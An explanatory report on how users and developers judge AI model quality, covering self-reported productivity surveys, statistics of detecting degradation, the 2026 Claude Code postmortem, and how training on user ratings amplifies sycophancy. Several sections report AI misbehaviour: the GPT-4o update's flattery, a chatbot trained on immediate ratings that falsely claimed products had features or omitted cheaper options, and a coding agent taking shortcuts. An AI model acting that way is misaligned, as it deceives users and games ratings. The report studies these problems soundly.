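Faster coding also doesn't guarantee an equal gain in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that across 718 firms, AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer who judges AI by their own part of the work could therefore be right about their own speed but overestimate the benefit to the firm.

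### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

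People can truthfully report a large speedup even when AI has added little value to their work. In an example adapted from METR, a researcher spends 90% of a week on work that AI doesn't speed up and 10% on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth little, AI has barely increased the value of the week's work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly argues that estimates of how long AI-assisted code would have taken to write by hand give only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently.

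Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. If value rose in line with speed, that equals a 23% time saving, which is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at the time and far from what METR measured. The respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so they may have been right about themselves. But the agreement between the two sets of self-reports is not evidence that either is correct, since people can accurately remember a mistaken belief.

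The largest claims look doubtful. METR examined seven respondents who put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to.

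Self-reports can also change sharply as tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought their gains had risen over a similar period. Atlassian may have surveyed different people the second time, or developers who have grown used to AI may now compare it with last year's AI instead of with working by hand.

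METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. They may have known about the first trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, the explanation METR weakly favours. They may instead have corrected too far, treating a result about early-2025 tools as if it still applied. Or their gains may really have been smaller, because their tasks suited AI less well or because they had less freedom to switch to tasks that suited it better. METR did not measure how much AI actually helped its staff, so there is no way to tell from the survey which explanation is right.

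## Can users tell when a model has got worse?

Companies often change AI products without renaming them, so a user's past results may come from a system that no longer exists. To notice a decline, the user has to compare recent results with earlier ones. Users rarely have enough results to do this, even if they remember them all perfectly.

### Bad weeks with an unchanged model

Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a week and it succeeds at 90% of them. If the tasks are independent, the probability of exactly k failures in a week is

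C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20. Adding this up for four failures or more gives about 13%. Roughly one week in eight will therefore bring at least twice the usual number of failures, although the model hasn't changed.

| Success rate | Four or more failures in one week | Four or more in two weeks running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 13% | 2% |
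| 85% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 59% | 35% |

If the success rate drops to 85%, most weeks will still look normal. A bad week is only about 2.6 times as likely after the drop as before it, so a programmer who thought there was a 5% chance of a decline should raise that to about 12% after one bad week. If they know the old success rate exactly, they would need about 250 tasks, or three months of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they have to estimate the old rate from their own results, they need about 540 tasks from before the drop and 540 from after it.

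Users find it just as hard to tell when a model has been fixed. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user who tested the model again reported that they "cannot tell if the issue has been fixed".

Among 100,000 such programmers, about 13,000 will have a bad week even if the model hasn't changed, and nearly 1,800 will have two in a row. If one of them complains online, many readers will have had the same experience, while those who had a normal week have little reason to reply. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* quotes a Reddit user in 2024 who wanted an investigation because "too many people are agreeing with me in the comments".

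Some users' success rates will fall even though the model hasn't changed. About 12% of new users will have no failures in their first week. Those who subscribe because of that can expect two failures in the next week. Others give the model harder work as they come to trust it. If it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, a user who goes from 20% hard tasks to 40% will see its success rate fall from 90% to 85%. People may also become better at spotting faults. When users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, an OpenAI vice-president suggested that heavier use makes people notice more problems, according to the German broadcaster DW.

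A company has far more data than any user, but it may see complaints more clearly than success rates. Suppose 1,000 of these programmers complain whenever they have a bad week. If the model hasn't changed, the company will get about 133 complaints a week. If the success rate falls to 85% for a tenth of the users, the company will get about 155, but a sixth more users with an unchanged model would produce the same number.

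### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that uses a Claude model to read, write and run code. In March and April 2026, many developers complained that it had got worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that it ignored instructions, took unsuitable shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work.

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Laurenzo reported that in late February the model began reading less before changing code, and that users had to correct it more often. The report linked these changes to a sharp fall in how much the model reasoned.

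Other users disagreed about whether anything was wrong. In the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*, many recognised the symptoms, and some were relieved that others had noticed them too. Several heavy users had seen no problem, and one pointed to an independent tracker that showed none. Some of the satisfied users broke their work into small, planned steps, which one thought would make up for a model that skipped its own research. Another user found that the share of their messages to Claude containing swear words had risen 2.2-fold in a week, and concluded that either the model or their own patience had degraded.

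Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April. He said that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so saved sessions no longer contained it, and that this had probably distorted the analysis. But he also confirmed two changes that affected how much the model reasoned. Since February the model had determined how long it reasoned, and since early March its default effort had been medium, though users could set it back to high. Cherny said Anthropic had announced the lower default in a message inside the product.

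Some of the most widely shared evidence was poor. On 12 April, an account that tests how often models make things up announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. As VentureBeat reports, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee said the company did not degrade its models to cope with demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims.

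On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and less use of tokens | Less reasoning unless users chose a higher setting |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made its choices |
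| An instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The model had not changed, and neither had the service through which other companies' software uses it. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic wrote that it began investigating in early March, but the reports were at first "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". The company's annualised revenue had also more than tripled since the end of 2025, so complaints would probably have increased anyway.

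Anthropic did not at first reproduce the faults, either in staff use or in its own tests. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The lower default was different, because tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and Anthropic had judged the trade worthwhile. The instruction to keep text short had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. If that meant a fall from 90% to 87%, our programmer would need about 670 tasks, or eight months' work, to detect it, but the instruction was in place for only four days.

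The postmortem showed that Laurenzo was right to think something was wrong, but it did not confirm the whole report. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms closely match the three causes, though not every claim is verified. The report put the start of the decline in February, but the earliest change in the postmortem came on 4 March. Laurenzo also wrote on Hacker News that the problem occurred with effort set to maximum, which a lower default effort setting would not explain. Laurenzo believed that Anthropic was cutting the model's reasoning when demand was high, which Anthropic denies.

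It is still unclear how much worse Claude Code became. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the head of a security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which the new Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. But two older Claude models had done so in 51% and 50% of tasks, so these tests are little evidence of a decline.

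Fixing the faults did not restore everyone's trust. Nolan quotes a user who appreciated the postmortem but did not believe all the problems were solved, and others who felt Anthropic had made them doubt their own judgement. InfoQ describes a user who thought the instruction to be brief was still there, wrote a script to counteract it, and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user knew the script was running, and people can credit even a sham AI with improving their work.

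### Other waves of complaints

Eight months earlier, faults in the systems that run Claude had also made it worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that from 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Two other bugs corrupted some answers, for example by inserting Thai characters into English text.

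Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

An average can hide a decline like this one, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Suppose the model fails at 10% of tasks on the right server and 20% on the wrong one. If 16% of tasks go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate is only 11.6%. A user stuck there for a week has a 59% chance of at least four failures in 20 tasks. That user may have better evidence of a problem than the company's average, while other users can truthfully say they see nothing wrong.

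In August 2024, by contrast, users said that Claude had begun to forget tasks and struggle with basic coding, but nobody established that it had got worse. Anthropic replied on 26 August that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the system that runs it (Willison, 2024). This makes a decline less likely but does not rule one out. The user whose complaint started the discussion blamed Claude's website, and Anthropic could have made much the same statement in April 2026, when the faults were in the product built around the model.

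OpenAI investigated its coding agent Codex in October 2025 and found several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex, and more of their sessions ran so long that the model had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made its work less accurate.

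The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes a security measure, released on 1 October 2025, that stopped programs run by Codex from finding some of the software libraries they needed. On affected computers, one mathematical test took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. Most users would have noticed nothing, and OpenAI fixed the problem only in January 2026, after johnzfitch traced the cause.

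Users complained of forgetfulness in both 2024 and 2026, so the symptoms alone did not distinguish the confirmed declines from the unconfirmed one. In the confirmed cases, someone found a dated change and could show what it did. Users helped most when they gave engineers something to reproduce. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the 2026 faults thanks to people who sent reports through the product or posted "specific, reproducible examples".

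### Were the doubters wrong?

It would be hindsight bias to conclude from the 2026 postmortem that anyone who doubted the complaints was foolish. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, from August 2025, Willison found one confirmed fault notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The following April, in a post about *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems", and the two statements can both be correct.

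Suppose one in ten waves of complaints follows a hidden fault, and a wave as large and detailed as the one in 2026 is four times as likely with a fault as without one. The chance of a fault after such a wave is then about 31%. Someone who thought in early April that a hidden fault was unlikely would have been reasoning well, even though there was one.

This defence has limits. By 6 April, Cherny had confirmed that the default effort was lower, so it was no longer reasonable to insist that nothing had changed. Telling users that they are imagining things also requires much stronger evidence than doubting their claims. The bug that erased the model's reasoning was active when Cherny replied, and he did not mention it.

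The same caution applies to the users who complained. Some of them may have had a week of poor results by chance and been right about the decline by luck. If they now trust their own judgement of a model's quality more, they may be too confident the next time it seems to get worse.

### Experiments with changing reliability

Experimenters can set an automated aid's reliability and see whether users' trust changes with it. In a real product, nobody knows exactly how much a model's quality changed or when.

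*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange. The colours were split 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten percentage points. Participants were not told which answers were right.

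Trust stayed about level in both groups, but reliance changed. When the aid disagreed with them, participants in the rising group became more likely over time to switch to its answer, while those in the falling group became less likely to do so. These trends differed reliably between the groups, although neither was clear on its own. Holland and colleagues also describe a similar earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

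People may be able to adjust how much they rely on an aid without noticing that it has changed. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and the aid's errors are independent of the participant's. The participant is then wrong in 30% of their disagreements if the aid is right half the time, and in all of them if the aid is always right. If people are less sure of their answers when they are wrong, they will defer more often to the better aid, regardless of how good they think it is.

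*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 80 people learned the correct answer after every image. Even with this feedback, which should make a change easier to see, trust did not follow reliability. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and the gap between the groups did not detectably narrow.

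Ordinary learning does not easily explain the lasting gap in trust between the two groups. Halfway through, the aid had been right 90% of the time for the falling group and 60% for the rising group, so the falling group had good reason to trust it more. By the end, it had been right on 225 of 300 images for both. Under the counting rule, people with the same starting beliefs should then have trusted it equally. If people gave more weight to recent answers, the rising group should have trusted it more. The gap suggests that first impressions mattered more than they should have. However, the published statistics seem to treat each person's six blocks of images as separate observations, which would make the gap look more certain than it is.

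The result also conflicts with the ship-classification experiment by Strickland and colleagues, in which most people's estimates responded to recent results. The studies' different questions may have contributed to this conflict. Strickland and colleagues asked how likely the aid was to be right next time, while Holland and Neyedli asked people how far they agreed that they could trust it. After a few errors, someone might lower their estimate of the aid's chance of being right without changing how far they agree that they can trust it.

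Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied a temporary decline, which is closer to what happened with Claude Code. They had 131 people sort images with advice from a mock AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

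The drop to 75% barely affected how much people said they trusted the AI. This may be because there was little to notice. Participants rated their trust after every 48 images, and the first rating to include the drop covered about eight errors, compared with about five in the rating before. Trust fell after the larger drops and did not clearly recover when the advice improved, although participants' performance returned to its earlier level. (The paper's abstract says that trust rose after the decline, but its results and conclusion say that it fell.)

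Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning helps. They told about half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They told the others that it could make some errors, but didn't advise caution. The group told to be cautious accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups accepted about 85% of the correct advice, though a more detailed analysis suggested that the group told to be cautious benefited slightly less from it. Participants saw the warning only once, before they began. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce overreliance.

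## What happens when models are trained on users' judgements?

The Claude Code faults were in the product around the model, but a developer can also make the model itself worse by training it on users' ratings. Training makes a model better at earning high ratings, and a user who misjudges an answer will give it the wrong rating.

### How ratings become training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

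1. Users or paid raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, to predict those choices.
3. The developer adjusts the AI so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model usually treats the choice between answers A and B as depending on the difference between their scores:

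probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the AI using the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Bias enters in the first step, because the data show which answer raters chose but not why. If raters often choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the reward model will learn to reward confidence.

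A rater's general trust in the AI matters less when they choose between two answers than when they rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone who thinks too highly of everything the AI writes will overrate both answers, and the two errors cancel out when they choose between them. Biases that favour one kind of answer over another, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, affect both kinds of rating.

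### Why more raters do not solve the problem

If 30% of raters choose the worse answer by accident, the better answer will still win about 700 of a thousand comparisons, and the reward model will correctly score it higher. But if raters have a 60% chance of preferring an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it, the reward model will learn to score the agreeing answer higher. Collecting more comparisons won't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the raters' preference more precise.

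Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In the ideal version of the third step, the chance of each answer changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for the score. In an invented example, a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. That preference corresponds to a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β.

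| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons, but with strong optimisation the model gives it only 4% of the time.

A developer can also use the reward model without retraining the AI, by generating several answers and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. If answers that agree with the mistake always score higher, even by a tiny margin, the top-scoring answer of eight will agree with it 94% of the time. Neither retraining nor selection can amplify agreement with a particular mistake if the original model never agrees with it.

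Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the AI's behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, a developer needs some way to recognise when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong.

### Ratings given before the outcome

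Besides agreeing with users, an AI can earn undeserved ratings by raising their expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that the value of advice often depends on what happens after the user acts on it. Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict that outcome, and the conversation itself influences their prediction.

Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user decides to do and what happens as a result. The rater sees this outcome before giving feedback. Simulation avoids exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the AI described the options, so the AI can't improve it by making false promises.

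The researchers tested the method mainly with a shopping chatbot. A customer chose between three products, such as televisions, and needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one was worth 1.

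When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, the ratings rose as the customers' results got worse. By the end, one version had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average result was −0.71. At least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, and on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training the same model with simulated outcomes raised the average result to 0.18. With DPO, the average result was −0.51 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training with simulated outcomes. The researchers saw the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

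A larger language model simulated the customers and raters in these training experiments. To check whether its preferences were realistic, the researchers gave ten of the scenarios to 30 people each. In all ten, most people preferred the same chatbot as the model did, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

They also had 200 people each shop with one of two finished chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their needs and were allowed to return it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

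| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. A developer who compared them only on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

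In most of these experiments, raters had only partial hindsight, meaning they learned whether the product the customer bought met the requirement, but nothing about the products the customer turned down. With oracle hindsight, raters had all the information. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, but it allows a different kind of deception. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a $950 model that had them and left out a suitable one at $770. The customer bought the $950 model, found that it had the right racks and could not know that they had overpaid.

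Participants who didn't buy anything got no further information, so if a chatbot had wrongly put them off a good product, their second rating would not have reflected that. The supervisor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's paper has the same problem with patients who never have a biopsy.

### Why knowing the outcome can improve a rating

Showing raters the outcome can help a developer train a model, even though outcomes distort people's judgements of past decisions. The students who marked a physician down because a patient died were being unfair, but a developer can use unfair ratings as long as they are higher, on average, for advice that leads to better results. Averaging over thousands of cases largely removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of false promises.

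Luck played little part in the shopping experiments. The chatbot already had information about each product's features, so an unsuitable purchase was usually a sign of bad advice.

Hindsight bias is a greater danger than luck, because it can push many ratings in the same direction. Suppose an AI's advice saves an hour nine times out of ten and wastes two hours the tenth time, for an average saving of 42 minutes. If raters score each result by the time gained or lost, training will encourage the advice. But if every failure looks foreseeable afterwards, and raters therefore treat it as five times as bad, the average score will equal a loss of six minutes. Training will then discourage good advice, and the AI may become as defensive as the experts in Madarász's model. Liang and colleagues did not test this. Outcome information is most useful when the AI could have known the relevant facts,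 and riskier when raters blame it for things that nobody could have known.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

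OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can make a flattering answer score higher overall than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores one point higher on the main signal, and the flattering answer scores two points higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although neither signal has changed.

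OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It had used users' approval both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it, so a bias in that approval could affect the model and the test that should have caught the problem.

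The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, feedback and other signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

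This account makes it plausible that thumbs-up data contributed to the problem, but it doesn't establish how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from training the model without the new signal.

### How much flattery do users reward?

Experiments suggest that people prefer an AI that takes their side to one that opposes them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied 1,604 people in two experiments. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI's response. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. The AI either supported them or told them they were in the wrong.

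In both experiments, participants rated the supportive AI's answers 9% higher in quality. They trusted its abilities 6% to 8% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many of them did not recognise the flattery.

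But the critical AI in the second experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so people may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot is more useful for predicting how training on users' ratings will change such a chatbot.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no extra instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers, it ended up with the right answer 82% of the time with the accuracy instructions, 60% with no extra instructions and 9% with the strongly sycophantic ones. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with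 one of the versions.

Participants trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one (3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26) and found it less satisfying (3.76 compared with 4.41). The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and participants never saw how the model did on the accuracy test, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants may also have rated the accurate version lower because of its tone.

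*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra sycophancy can even lower ratings slightly. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in tasks such as investing money and forecasting share prices, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial preference than against it. Participants rated a more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

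Other studies suggest a similar limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to moderately supportive, then fell as the answers became sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two studies) and more when they found it enthusiastic (0.24 and 0.25). Trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically the chatbot seemed to agree with them. A model that agrees with users without fawning over them might therefore avoid the loss of trust.

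These results suggest that users reward support up to roughly the level that ordinary chatbots already provide. If so, ratings would discourage developers from making a model much more critical, but should not keep pushing them to make it more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

Training could still make a model more supportive than users like, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. If raters mostly compare blunt answers with mildly supportive ones, a reward model may learn that more support is better without learning where people start to dislike it. Users may also enjoy a compliment the first time and tire of it after a week, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

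### When people correct the AI

Some raters check an AI's work instead of choosing between answers. For example, an AI may suggest labels for thousands of documents, and raters correct them before they are used to train another model. Here, unlike in comparisons, a rater's general trust in AI can directly affect the data, because any error the rater overlooks is included in the next model's training.

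Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they marked more correct figures as wrong. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This is a correlation, however, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better checkers.

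The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored people on seven figures, four of which were wrong. Suppose a trusting rater misses 40% of errors and rejects 20% of correct figures, while a sceptical rater misses 30% and rejects 25%. With four errors in seven, the sceptical rater judges 72% of the figures correctly and the trusting rater 69%. But if only one figure in ten is wrong, the sceptical rater judges about 75% correctly and the trusting rater 78%. Sceptical raters are therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong.

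Whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to how well participants checked the rest. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not help either. Participants reported fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for each one. A developer that asks for corrections may therefore get fewer error reports than one that only asks whether something is wrong.

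Hiring more raters won't remove these errors if most of them share the same attitude. The participants who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. Beck and colleagues also cite research by Fort and Sagot, which found that people's labelling errors are more systematic when they start from a machine's suggestions than when they work alone.

Correcting an AI may change what people think of it. In the first experiment of *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people to check 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces with boxes. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also corrected its mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes. The system's accuracy stayed at 80%, but some participants believed it was learning from their feedback.

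Honeycutt and colleagues report in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. That result comes mainly from their earlier study, in which the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The new experiment gave weaker support. People who corrected the boxes perceived a larger decline in the system's performance than the others did, but the differences in trust and perceived accuracy were not statistically significant. The experiment also reused data from the earlier study for two of its four groups, so it was not a fully independent test. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

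Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system listed the five words that best revealed a passage's subject, and some participants could change this list. The choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. Giving this feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed at about 80%. The earlier participants, who checked faces, had thought their system became less accurate.

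Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. Redrawing a box fixes an obvious mistake, while changing a list of words may feel like teaching the system to think as the user does. However, the experiments also differed in material, number of items and kind of correction. Deciding whether a passage was about history was also no more subjective than finding a face. To isolate the effect of subjectivity, researchers would need to vary it within a single task.

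## What helps people learn how good a model is?

People who check an AI's work overlook some of its errors, and most users check too little of it, or the wrong part of it, to learn its real error rate. Better habits can help, but each takes time and corrects only some of these distortions.

### Checking a random sample

Many people already check AI output, but rarely at random. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. The researchers warn that people who wait for a suspicious answer may miss errors that are hard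 to spot.

A user can avoid this by rolling a die for each output and checking it whenever the die shows a six. They should roll before reading the output, so that its appearance can't influence the choice. The number of checks they need depends on the accuracy p and the margin of error d they will accept:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If an AI is right 90% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 138 checks (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). At two minutes each, they take more than four and a half hours. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. A short run of successes is weak evidence, since a user who checks 30 random outputs and finds no errors still can't rule out an error rate of 9% at the same confidence level.

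Random checks waste effort if the user can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong, but the user can combine random and targeted checks. Suppose 100 outputs contain ten errors, six of them in the 20 outputs that look most suspicious. The user checks all 20, plus a random 20 of the other 80, and catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. On average, they find 4.8 errors in the suspicious group and 0.8 in the random one. Each randomly checked output represents four outputs, so the estimate is 4.8 + 4 × 0.8, or 8 errors in 100, the same as a fully random audit would give on average. Dividing the 5.6 errors found by the 40 checks would instead give 14%.

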